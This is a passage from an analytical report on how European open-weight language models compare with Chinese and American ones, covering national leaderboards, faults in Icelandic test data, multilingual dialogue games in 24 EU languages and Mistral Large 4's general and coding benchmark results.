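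The remaining advantage adds about 2 points to Apertus 8B's score and 6 to EuroLLM-9B's relative to Llama, which is enough to change some rankings. EuroLLM-9B trails Llama on Global-MMLU but beats it by 4 points on Swiss questions. EuroLLM-22B goes from 7 points behind the American OLMo 3.1 32B to 5 points ahead.

Surprisingly, EuroLLM gains more than Apertus on questions about Switzerland, Apertus's home country. This may reflect language coverage rather than local knowledge, since Global-MMLU includes languages that EuroLLM does not support.

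The larger Apertus model trails even on questions about Switzerland, its home country. On SwitzerlandQA, Gemma 4 31B scores 8 points higher than Apertus 1.5 70B, and Llama 3.3 70B scores more than 4 points higher. The Apertus team used SwitzerlandQA and INCLUDE while developing the model, so its scores on both tests may be slightly inflated.

The Apertus team's records show how hard it is to add local knowledge late in training. Apertus 1.5 8B scored 56.9 on INCLUDE after the first stage of instruction training and still scored 56.9 after three more stages. Over those three stages, its Global-MMLU score rose by 3.5 points and its English MMLU score by almost 5. The later stages seem to have made the model better at answering test questions without teaching it more about the places INCLUDE covers. Continued pretraining on local text works better. In the Swedish newspaper experiment, it doubled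 a Mistral model's score on questions about Sweden.

### How EuroEval ranks models

EuroEval is a public set of leaderboards for European languages. It began as ScandEval, a benchmark for small Scandinavian models that analyse text. Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Encoder vs Decoder*, extended it to models that write text, in eight Germanic languages. By October 2025 it covered 18 European languages, according to Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*

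*Evaluation of Language Models in the Generative Era* (Nielsen, 2024) lists seven tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, spotting ungrammatical sentences, picking out names, answering questions about a passage, writing summaries, answering general-knowledge questions and using common sense. Only one mainly tests knowledge, so a model that handles Danish well but knows little can still rank fairly high.

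The software uses few-shot prompting, showing the model a few solved examples before each question. Base models can be tested this way because the examples show them the format. A lucky choice of examples or questions could raise a model's score, so the software draws new samples of both ten times and averages the results.

It then combines the tasks into one number, roughly as follows:

rank score ≈ 1 + average of (best model's score − this model's score) / standard deviation

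The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary on a test, and dividing by it makes results comparable across tests with different scales. A model that came first on every test would get 1, and one that trailed the best by one standard deviation on average would get 2, so lower is better. Because the rank score depends on the best model, a model's score can get worse when someone adds a stronger one.

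In Nielsen's Danish results from November 2024, where lower scores are better, a version of GPT-4 scored 1.16, Google's Gemma 2 27B 1.45 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 1.47. A Danish adaptation of that Llama scored 1.39, less than a tenth of a standard deviation better than the original. It was the best model from a Danish developer in the selection.

### Denmark's one-billion-parameter model

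In August 2026 Mimir, a much smaller Danish model with 1 billion parameters, ranked high on EuroEval. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and other institutions trained it from scratch. Lundgreen (2026) reports in *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models*, an article on the university's website, that Mimir performs on a par with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in Danish and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in English. Lundgreen also reports that it is competitive with Apertus 70B and with Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters.

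This is a remarkable result for a model that runs on a laptop, but it doesn't mean that Mimir knows as much as a model 120 times its size. OpenAI trained gpt-oss mostly on English text, so it is weaker in Danish than its size suggests. About 22% of Mimir's training data was Danish, and another 5% involved translation to or from Danish. Its developers also trained it on specific tasks similar to those in EuroEval, such as summarising a text and finding errors. That is a sensible way to build a useful small model, but it probably raises Mimir's EuroEval scores more than its ability to do other things.

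Other tests do show a difference. Danish Foundation Models, the collaboration behind Mimir, says the model competes with Google's small Gemma 4 E2B. *DFM Mimir AWQ FP4*, a model card for a compressed version, reports that the original Mimir scored 89.9 on the math test GSM8K, slightly above Gemma's 88.3. But Gemma leads by 18 points on the harder MATH problems and by 17 on HumanEval, a programming test.

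The Danish comparison is also not independent, because all three researchers who extended EuroEval to generative models contributed to Mimir. They include EuroEval's creator, who now publishes as Dan Saattrup Smart. This is less of a problem than it would be with a private benchmark, because anyone can download the model and the test software and repeat the comparison.

If Mimir does match Apertus 70B in Danish, training for the language matters much more than size on these tasks. If so, a public model covering hundreds of languages may struggle to beat a small national model on that country's leaderboard, even if it contains far more knowledge overall. Commercial models that aren't built for one country can also do well, as Mistral's Ministral 3 8B did on the general Swedish tests.

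### Iceland's leaderboard

The Icelandic technology company Miðeind runs the *Icelandic LLM leaderboard*, which combines six tests and separates knowledge of the language from knowledge of the country. One test requires models to put 300 adjective-noun pairs into all four Icelandic cases, singular and plural. Another uses questions drawn from the Icelandic Wikipedia, and a third is the Belebele reading test.

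The table shows some results from June 2025. The best model overall was closed. The GPT-SW3 row shows the entry whose design and size match the 20-billion-parameter version of AI Sweden's Nordic model.

| Model | Average of six tests | Word endings | Reading | Icelandic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 82.6 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5 | 77.3 | 87.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.6 | 48.2 | 86.0 | 21.7 |
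| Qwen, 73 billion parameters | 41.7 | 4.5 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Mistral, 12 billion parameters | 36.1 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-SW3, 21 billion parameters | 28.1 | 17.7 | 18.0 | 10.4 |

GPT-SW3, which was built in the region, beat the Chinese Qwen model on Icelandic facts and word endings with less than a third as many parameters. Its average score was still far lower because Qwen did much better on reading. GPT-SW3's reading score was below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. Better instruction training might have fixed that.

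DeepSeek and Llama beat GPT-SW3 at everything, including Icelandic facts. Both are much larger, and a model with enough parameters and training text evidently learns a fair amount about Iceland even if its developers make no special effort to teach it. These models are old, so the results are better evidence of this pattern than of which model is best at Icelandic today.

### Faults in the Icelandic tests

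Ingimundarson and colleagues checked the questions in 12 datasets that Miðeind and EuroEval use or provide for Icelandic. They sampled a random tenth of each dataset, up to 250 questions, for a total of 1,736. Three of the researchers, with backgrounds in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, independently marked each question as valid, flawed or severely flawed. "Severely flawed" covered wrong answers and very poor translations.

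The machine-translated tests were rated worst. In the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, no rater judged any of the 250 sampled questions valid. Less than a tenth of the MMLU sample was valid, though that sample had only 28 questions. In EuroEval's version of ARC, a science test, 20% of the questions were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In Miðeind's version, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both.

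Some of the mistakes are easy to understand without knowing Icelandic. One question in Miðeind's ARC turns Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson". One entry in the data published for EuroEval's version is the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times, although EuroEval's software has a filter for such cases. In Belebele, the answer to one question should be the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text has the word for the bird. Belebele's creators say they used only human translators, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the Icelandic translators used machine translation.

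Writing questions directly in Icelandic doesn't help much if nobody checks them. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) used Google's Gemini to write questions about Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. Volunteers rated the Icelandic questions at about 2.7 out of 3 for fluency, but Smart had told them to ignore whether the questions could be answered. Ingimundarson and colleagues found that fewer than half of the questions they sampled were valid. One question meant to ask about an Icelandic philosopher's parents, for example, asked about the parents of a man who does not appear in the article.

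Miðeind's Wikipedia questions were made in a similar way, but people checked and corrected every one, and the result was much better. The Icelandic version of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, had the fewest serious problems. People had translated it and adapted it to Iceland, and the raters found no severely flawed questions in their sample.

Text written by native speakers can still make a bad test when outsiders process it. EuroEval's grammar test takes real sentences and deletes a word or swaps two neighbouring words to make them ungrammatical. In Icelandic, the altered sentence is sometimes still correct. Much of the text comes from parliamentary speeches, and some supposedly correct sentences contain a note that the speaker of the house is ringing the bell. In another dataset, EuroEval treats proofreaders' stylistic changes as corrections of grammatical errors.

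The study has limitations. The raters knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. They agreed only moderately on three of the tests, though on HellaSwag they disagreed only about how bad the questions were. They also left out two datasets that some of them had helped create.

### What bad questions do to rankings

Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure whether the faults change any model's rank, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of the likely effect. Suppose that a share *f* of the questions is so bad that all models do equally well on them. Then:

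measured gap = (1 − *f*) × real gap

A real gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to 6.3 points with 37% of questions severely flawed, and to 9.3 with 7%. The order of the models would stay the same on average, but close models would be harder to tell apart. The actual effect is probably smaller, because models can often interpret a clumsy translation correctly.

Errors of this kind would shrink Qwen's measured lead, unless they favoured particular models. A Claude model might handle Icelandic written by Claude better, and GPT-4o wrote Miðeind's Wikipedia questions and grades the answers, which could help OpenAI's models. Either effect could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

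Like other translated tests, Belebele is less reliable for comparing languages than for comparing models in the same language. *TildeOpen-30b* reports that Gemma 2 27B scored 88.9% on Belebele in English and 70.8% in Icelandic. Some of that 18-point difference may come from the translation rather than from Gemma's Icelandic, so a government that used it to justify funding an Icelandic model could overstate the need.

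The damage to EuroEval's official Icelandic ranking is limited because the ranking leaves out HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC and MultiWikiQA, though people can still run those tests with the EuroEval software and publish the scores. The ranking still includes the faulty grammar test and a question set whose creators never meant it as a benchmark. One item in that set pairs an article about Kim Jong-un with a question about the capital of Bolivia.

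### Boards in other countries

Several countries have tried to avoid these problems by building tests from local material. Norway's NorEval consists of 24 human-made datasets, five of them new, and covers both written forms of Norwegian. *NorEval* (2025) also reports human scores, which show how much models can still improve. LTG Oslo's *NorEval dashboard* runs most tasks with four to six differently worded prompts, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't decide a model's score. Italy's EVALITA leaderboard also uses only native tasks and several prompts, and combines each model's best result with its average.

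*CLARIN-PT-LDB* (Silva, Gomes and Branco, 2026) presents the first leaderboard for European Portuguese, including a test of how well models fit Portuguese culture. A separate leaderboard is useful because most Portuguese text online is Brazilian, and a model can write fluent Portuguese that sounds foreign in Portugal. *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson, 2025) introduces a small handmade test, on which the best models of the time still had room for improvement.

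Models adapted from existing ones often do well in national tests. In Poland, Bielik beat both Qwen3-14B and the preview of EuroLLM-22B. Bielik builds on a Mistral model, so this is a success for European models, but not for one trained from scratch with public money. Other national models build on American ones. The National Library of Norway (2026) based its Borealis models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on Gemma 3.

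A national model can lose its lead when foreign developers release better ones. The blogger xezpeleta recalls in *zein hizkuntza eredu da hobea euskaraz* that no open-weight model handled Basque decently before Latxa, a model made for the language. Newer Qwen and Gemma models have since become noticeably better at Basque, so the blogger set up a ranking to see whether they had caught up with Latxa.

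A home-built model should have its best chance in Irish, because Irish is an official EU language with very little text online. Údarás na Gaeltachta, the Irish state agency for Irish-speaking regions, launched an Irish-language leaderboard with two universities in 2026. The agency's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Google's smaller Gemini model was doing better in Irish than its larger ones, and that a newly added open model had entered the top five. A model's overall size and strength evidently do not reliably predict how well it handles Irish, so an Irish public body would do well to check such a leaderboard before choosing a model.

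## Dialogue games in all 24 official languages

Knowledge and translation tests mostly require one reply at a time, but someone sorting out a pension with a chatbot also needs it to follow instructions over a whole conversation and act on each new message. In August 2026, Hakimov and colleagues published a test of these skills in all 24 official EU languages, including Irish and Maltese, which most other tests leave out. The two European models tested, Mistral Large 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, came last.

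### How the games work

Nine models played 14 games in 30 languages: the 24 official EU languages plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. In two-player games, the same model plays both sides. An ordinary computer program, called the game master, gives the models the rules, passes messages between the players and checks every move. The models guess words, negotiate over objects, navigate a map described in text, and describe a simple picture so that a partner can redraw it.

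In Taboo, one player describes a word without using that word or several related ones, and the other player guesses it. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) shows part of a game that Llama 3.1 405B played with itself. The word was "ugly", and the forbidden words were "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The describer's first clue was about something unpleasant to look at that often makes a bad impression. A program passed the clue to the guesser, which answered "eyesore", and the program then asked the describer for another clue.

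*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules for the original English version, which give the guesser three attempts. A correct first guess earns 100 points, a second 50 and a third 33. Players must begin each message with a set label, and a guess must be a single word. If a player keeps breaking these rules after a reminder, the program abandons the game.

The final score, called the clemscore, counts quality only in the games that a model finishes:

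clemscore = percentage of games completed × average quality / 100

Both figures are averages over the 14 games. In Irish, GLM-5.2 completed 76.4% of its games with an average quality of 53.0, so its clemscore was 76.4 × 53.0 / 100 = 40.5.

Each model played 400 games per language, for about 108,000 games in total. Chinese had only 380 because the researchers left out Wordle, which needs five-letter words. Scoring requires no human or model judge, and no reference answers written in languages such as Maltese. Memorised answers also help less than in an exam, since a model that knows the Wordle words still has to use the feedback on its guesses.

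### Chinese models lead the open-weight field

The first three columns of figures are averages over all 30 languages. The rest are clemscores in single languages.

| Model | Clemscore | Games completed (%) | Quality | English | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 88.8 | 96.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 78.9 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
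| GLM-5.2 | 62.6 | 88.0 | 71.0 | 65.6 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.5 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 64.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 53.0 | 82.4 | 63.9 | 68.2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.3 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 16.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9 | 82.7 | 56.6 | 55.6 | 32.4 | 40.1 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.5 | 67.1 | 59.3 | 54.6 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 16.0 | 47.7 | 32.9 | 21.4 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

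Among the open-weight models, GLM scored highest in 18 of the 24 official languages and DeepSeek in four, so Chinese models led in 22. Nvidia's Nemotron led in the other two, English and Portuguese. Both closed models beat every open-weight model in all 24 languages, although Claude led GLM by only 5.6 points in Greek.

Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but scored below the far smaller Gemma and Qwen, mainly because it left games unfinished. In the games it completed, it played slightly better than Qwen, though these may have been the easier ones. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that links several words, Mistral scored 34 in Polish and 0 in French. A French company's model is unlikely to be that much worse at French than at Polish, so it probably broke a formatting rule. Businesses can often fix this kind of failure with software that forces replies into the right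 format.

Apertus did well in one game, the Reference Game, in which a player describes one of three simple pictures so that a partner can pick it out. Apertus averaged 81 across the 30 languages, slightly ahead of GLM's 78. Each player makes only one move in this game, so mistakes cannot build up. In Wordle and in one of the map games, Apertus scored 0 in every language.

This seems at odds with its results on Multi-IF, another multi-turn benchmark, where EPFL's technical report ranks the 8B model first among those compared. But the user messages in Multi-IF are fixed in advance, while a bad move in the games leaves the player in a harder position or ends the game.

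The scores are hard to compare with human performance. When Schlangen and colleagues had people play four of the English games, their quality scores averaged 86.9 overall and 80.5 in Taboo. Nobody has measured human players in the other languages, so a score of 70 in Greek could be close to a typical Greek speaker's or well below it.

It is also unclear how closely the games match what users want from a chatbot. Hakimov and colleagues compared the English ranking of five models with their ranking on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. The two rankings agreed on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs. The games' ranking agreed with the one from BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, on only five pairs, which is what chance would produce. Nemotron came third in the English games but 91st on LMArena. The researchers think the games measure something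 that other tests don't. That is plausible, but five models are too few to show it, and a test that rewards strict obedience to rules may also favour models that people find dull to talk to.

Open-weight models have improved quickly. In the 2023 test, which had fewer games and was only in English, the best open-weight model scored 4.2, GPT-4 scored 59.5, and the only European model, Aleph Alpha's Luminous, scored 0.

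### The collapse in Irish and Maltese

All seven open-weight models scored lowest in Irish or Maltese. Their average score was 54 in English, 33 in Maltese and 26 in Irish. GLM's score in its weakest official language was 62% of its English score, and Apertus's was 11%. For the closed models, the figure was above 80%, with GPT-5.4 weakest in Romanian and Claude in Spanish.

DeepSeek is an exception, scoring 64.3 in Maltese, almost the same as in English. It did well in most of the Maltese games, so the score was probably not luck. Maltese speakers therefore have a downloadable alternative to closed models. But DeepSeek scored only 37.8 in Irish.

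In one map game, GLM scored 87 in Irish and 97 in English, so it clearly understood the Irish instructions. But in Taboo, it scored only 30 in Irish, compared with 92 in English. Moving between rooms in the map game takes only a few words, while Taboo requires a large vocabulary and a sense of how words relate to each other.

The open-weight models score higher in languages with more text online (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings) and, usually to a lesser degree, in languages with larger economies. The closed models' scores follow neither, and their correlations with web text are only 0.03 and 0.06. Richer countries also publish more text, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

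By the researchers' measure, Irish has three times the economic footprint of Latvian, but there is far less Irish text online. The open-weight models averaged 45 in Latvian and only 26 in Irish, which suggests that the shortage of text matters more than the economic footprint. The footprint probably overstates demand for Irish, though, because Irish speakers can use a chatbot in English.

### Do models play best in their home language?

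Qwen and GLM both had their highest scores in Chinese, at 61.7 and 71.3. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, did best in German, and Chinese was its tenth-best language. GPT-5.4 scored 91.3 in Chinese, 20 points more than GLM.

Even the Qwen and GLM results are weak evidence of a home advantage. Nemotron, an American model, also had its highest score in Chinese, just ahead of English. Leaving out Wordle, which almost every model plays badly, raised Chinese scores by 2 to 6 points. GLM's Chinese score was only 1.4 points above its Greek one, and Qwen's was 6.1 above its English one. But most models did unusually badly at the picture-drawing game in Chinese. GLM scored 18, compared with 96 in German, so its Chinese average might otherwise have been higher.

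The European models show no sign of performing better in the languages of their home countries. French was Mistral's ninth-best language, behind languages including Dutch, Swedish and Ukrainian. The Swiss model, Apertus, did best in Russian.

### Broken games and other weaknesses

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated the game files, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked them. Native speakers then checked six languages, of which only German, Greek and Hungarian are official EU languages. They found little to correct, but some of the other translations seem to have stopped games from working properly.

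In Clean Up, two players work together to sort objects into the right places. GPT-5.4 scored at least 99 in 28 languages but 5 in both Spanish and Portuguese, where no other model scored above 3. A fault in the game files is a far more likely explanation than nine models being unable to sort objects in two such widely spoken languages. There is a similar problem in Hot Air Balloon, a game about agreeing on what to throw overboard, where GPT-5.4 scored 7 in Romanian and at least 93 in every other language.

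These faults affect some of the study's conclusions. The researchers point out that the models scored higher in Serbian (55.8) than in Spanish (54.5), although Spanish has about 70 times as much text online. But the models averaged 53 at Clean Up in French, and a similar result in Spanish would raise the Spanish average by nearly 4 points, putting it ahead of Serbian. The same correction would put Portuguese ahead of Croatian, their other example. The link between the amount of web text and scores may therefore be stronger than the study suggests.

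Using OpenAI and Anthropic models as translators could also have helped GPT-5.4 and Claude, because models from the same company may use similar wording. This can't explain most of their lead, because GPT-5.4 also led the best open-weight model by 24 points in English, which required no translation.

Each model went through the games only once in each language, and its replies were partly random. With 400 games split unevenly among 14 types, chance alone would typically move a score by about 2 points in either direction. That is too little to explain the sharp drop in Irish, but GLM's scores in Greek and Chinese are too close to rank.

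In 12 of the 14 games, the researchers also limited each reply to 500 tokens, which is about 360 words of English but only 170 of Maltese. Most moves are short, but a model that writes out its reasoning before moving could reach the limit, especially in Maltese. The limit is unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps between languages, since Claude uses about 50% more tokens per word than the typical model and still did well.

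### What the same conversation costs

Hakimov and colleagues also calculated clemscore points per dollar, using list prices from July 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 on the English games at a cost of $24.70, or 3.7 points per dollar. It scored 84.9 on the Irish games at a cost of $53.80, or 1.6 points per dollar. A dollar therefore bought about 42% as many points in Irish as in English.

Across all the models, the median language other than English scored 10% lower than English and cost 31% more. Irish was much worse, with the median model costing 2.2 times as much as in English and scoring 58% of what it did in English.

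Tokenisers explain only part of the extra cost. Lithuanian and Latvian need a similar number of tokens per word, but GPT-5.4's games cost $53.60 in Lithuanian and $32.10 in Latvian. The Lithuanian games probably went on longer or needed more repeated attempts, which might not happen in other tasks, such as helping someone with a tax form.

Points per dollar can also overstate the value of a model that breaks the rules early, because it uses fewer tokens. Gemma's best value compared with English was in Portuguese and Spanish, the two languages where Clean Up seems to be broken. Clean Up allows much longer replies than most of the games, so ending it early saves a lot of money. Gemma also did strangely badly in English, scoring 17 in the Reference Game compared with 97 in German, which makes its other languages look like better value.

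An office choosing a model may care more about the actual prices than about the comparison with English. The full set of Greek games cost $34.70 with GPT-5.4, which scored 91.4, and $9.68 with GLM, which scored 69.9. GLM costs much less per point, but the saving is worth little if GLM fails in the conversations that matter to the office.

### The European models nobody has tested

The low European scores come from one commercial model and one small public one. The researchers left out EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra because each model takes two to four days to run in all 30 languages. They also left out the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, which Public AI uses, with reasoning, for its public chatbot. The 8B model's score of 16 is therefore a poor guide to what the chatbot's users would experience.

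A faulty setup may also have lowered Apertus's scores. The model was tested soon after its release, when the Swiss AI Initiative was still telling users to run it with modified versions of two standard software packages. But its strong results in the Reference Game suggest that it was working properly.

EuroLLM-22B would be the most informative model to add, because its developers deliberately trained it on Irish and Maltese. Its score might drop less from English to these languages than GLM's or Gemma's does. But the games depend heavily on following instructions, and EuroLLM-9B scored 27 points below Apertus 1.5 8B on Multi-IF. If the 22B model has the same weakness, it could fail to finish its games even if it writes good Irish.

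Mistral's result is out of date, but there appear to be no published results for its newer Large 4 in these games, nor any later run in all 24 languages. Large 3 fell behind mostly because it broke the games' rules, so better instruction training could have raised Mistral's score considerably without improving its Maltese.

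## General and coding benchmarks: Mistral against Chinese and US open weights

Mistral Large 4 is the only European model in the same class as the largest open-weight models from China and the United States, but it came out too late to be included in the dialogue games. When Mistral released the weights in October 2026, it was level with the best Chinese open-weight models at coding and some way behind them on a broader index. Within weeks, a newer Chinese model was much further ahead on that index, and an American one had also overtaken Mistral Large 4.

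### What Mistral built

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its paid service on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October. In between, it trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that work. Large 4 accepts text and images, can take in a million tokens at once and has three reasoning settings.

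The model, nicknamed Le Chonk by the company, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). It is a mixture of experts, with sets of 128 small networks. A router sends each token to four networks in a set, and one more network processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 49 billion parameters, fewer than the 70 billion in the larger Apertus.

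Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, puts the training time at roughly two months, which works out at about 5.5 million GPU hours. EuroHPC granted OpenEuroLLM more GPU hours, but Mistral's chips are several times faster than the ones that trained Prelude.

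Large 4's licence lets anyone download, change and use the model commercially, but a company that offers it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. For example, a ministry can run the model on its own servers for free, while a Czech firm hosting it for ministries would need the separate licence. Kimi K3's licence exempts smaller companies.

### The general index

The most widely quoted independent results come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In many of the tests, the model works as an agent, running commands and editing files over hundreds of steps. One test, AA-Briefcase, consists of tasks from business projects with thousands of source files.

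An index score is not a percentage of correct answers. In AA-Briefcase, for example, judges compare models' work in pairs and also mark it against a checklist. Artificial Analysis turns the results into a rating, as in chess, and converts the rating to a score:

score = (rating − 500) / 2000

A rating of 1,000 therefore counts as 25%. Another part of the index gives models a higher score when they decline to answer than when they make up an answer.

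*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the preview of Large 4 scored 38, behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The preview beat Z.ai's older GLM-5.2, which Artificial Analysis scored at 34 and which was the best open-weight model in the dialogue games.

On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version, and the preview's score fell from 38 to 25. *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article from Le Fil IA, a French news site written by AI agents, reports that tests with private questions or secret answers now make up 60% of the index. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. This fits the earlier evidence that public tests overstate open models' abilities, although the new version also changed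 the kinds of task. Mistral's 13-point loss was typical, so there is no sign that it had tuned its model to public tests more than its Chinese rivals.

The table gives Artificial Analysis' listed scores on the new index from late November. The score for Inkling 2 Mini comes from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Active per token | Index |
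|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent (China) | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
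| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI (China) | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines (US) | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection (US) | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia (US) | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

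(Mistral's figure of 49 billion active parameters leaves out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which Artificial Analysis counts.)

Large 4 trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by 20 points and the other large Chinese models in the table by 4 to 9. Size doesn't explain the smaller gaps, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has about half as many parameters as Large 4 and uses less than a third as many per token.

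According to Maier, Mistral's model card describes Large 4 as the best open-weight model from the West, behind the leading Chinese ones. That description was only just fair on 29 October, because Meta's Muse Spark Open had tied with the preview at 25. A week later, Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small. The company initially kept the weights closed while outsiders tested the model's safety (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026), but Artificial Analysis was listing it among open-weight models before the end of November. Europe's best model is therefore 5 points behind the best American open-weight model.

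The bottom half of the table matters more for an organisation with a single server. Qwen3.8 27B scores only 6 points below Large 4 with about a fortieth of the parameters. It compensates for its small size with long outputs, so a task takes 38 minutes and costs $3.53 on average, compared with 20 minutes and $2.06 for Large 4. Inkling 2 Mini matches Qwen's score in 9 minutes for $0.59. Customers who don't need to hold the weights have an even better option in OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna, which scores 28 at $0.15 per task.

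The extra three weeks of training improved Large 4's efficiency more than its general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists scores of 25 for the preview and 26 for the final model on the same version of the index, while the cost per task fell from $4.21 to $2.06 and the time from 40 minutes to 20.

### The coding tests

Mistral's strongest claims are about coding. In its announcement of the weights, Mistral called Large 4 the "best open-weight model for coding" and gave these scores, in per cent:

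| Test | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 | Beam 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 17.3 | 2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41 | 40 | 31 | 21 | 3 |

The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 with open-source maintainers. Each of its 132 tasks requires a change to a real project, and the score reflects whether a maintainer would accept the result. Hidden tests check that the code works, and a model judges the attempt against further criteria. An attempt that fails any essential criterion scores zero, even if the code runs.

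In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model types commands to complete 66 tasks, such as administering a system, processing data or training another model. A task counts as solved only if the result passes every check. The tasks are public, unlike FrontierCode's, so a developer could train a model on them.

With so few tasks, luck has a large effect. For a test with *n* tasks and a share *p* solved, chance typically moves a score by about

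√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

in either direction. That is about 3.5 points for Large 4 on FrontierCode and 6 on Terminal-Bench. Giving the model three attempts at each task, as Artificial Analysis does, reduces these figures, but at best to about 2 and 3.5 points.

Large 4 leads DeepSeek by 0.4 points on FrontierCode, or about half a task, and GLM-5.3 by 1 point on Terminal-Bench, or two attempts out of 198. Both leads are too small to be meaningful. Its 20-point lead over Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench is too large to be luck, and its 13-point improvement over the preview's score of 28 probably is too. American open-weight models do very badly on this test, with Muse Spark Open at 6%. The best closed models are well ahead of all of them, and Nolan gives 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

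The company also cites Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, on which Large 4 scored 48%, level with GLM-5.3. In October this index combined Terminal-Bench, SWE-Atlas-QnA (a set of questions about existing code) and DeepSWE (a set of software engineering tasks). *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported DeepSWE scores of 62% for the preview and 61% for GLM-5.3.

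Mistral had given the preview a combined score of 49.8%, higher than the final model's, even though the final model did much better on Terminal-Bench. Either Large 4 got worse on the other tests or Artificial Analysis changed how it ran or combined them. A change in the tests seems more likely, because Artificial Analysis ran the October tests privately before it publicly launched its testing software.

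Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 for the same score. But it uses more parameters per token, 52 billion against 40 billion, so the saving in computing is only about 30%. That would still matter to a firm running coding agents all day on its own machines.

In a blind coding comparison that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, human graders also preferred Large 4's answers to those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on 64% of prompts and to DeepSeek's on 56%, but to Claude Opus 5.5's on only 22%. Mistral had an interest in the outcome, but these margins are much wider than those on the automatic tests, and the preview also ranked ahead of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in an earlier blind test.

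The claim to lead in cybersecurity is weaker. Pierre Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular". But on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and patching security flaws, Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 at 51%, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. On one part of that index, the preview scored 82%, more than any other model, open or closed. Maier points out that leading closed models scored near zero there because they refused the task, so the test partly measures willingness, which is useful to a security team during an attack, rather than skill.

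### Later rivals in coding

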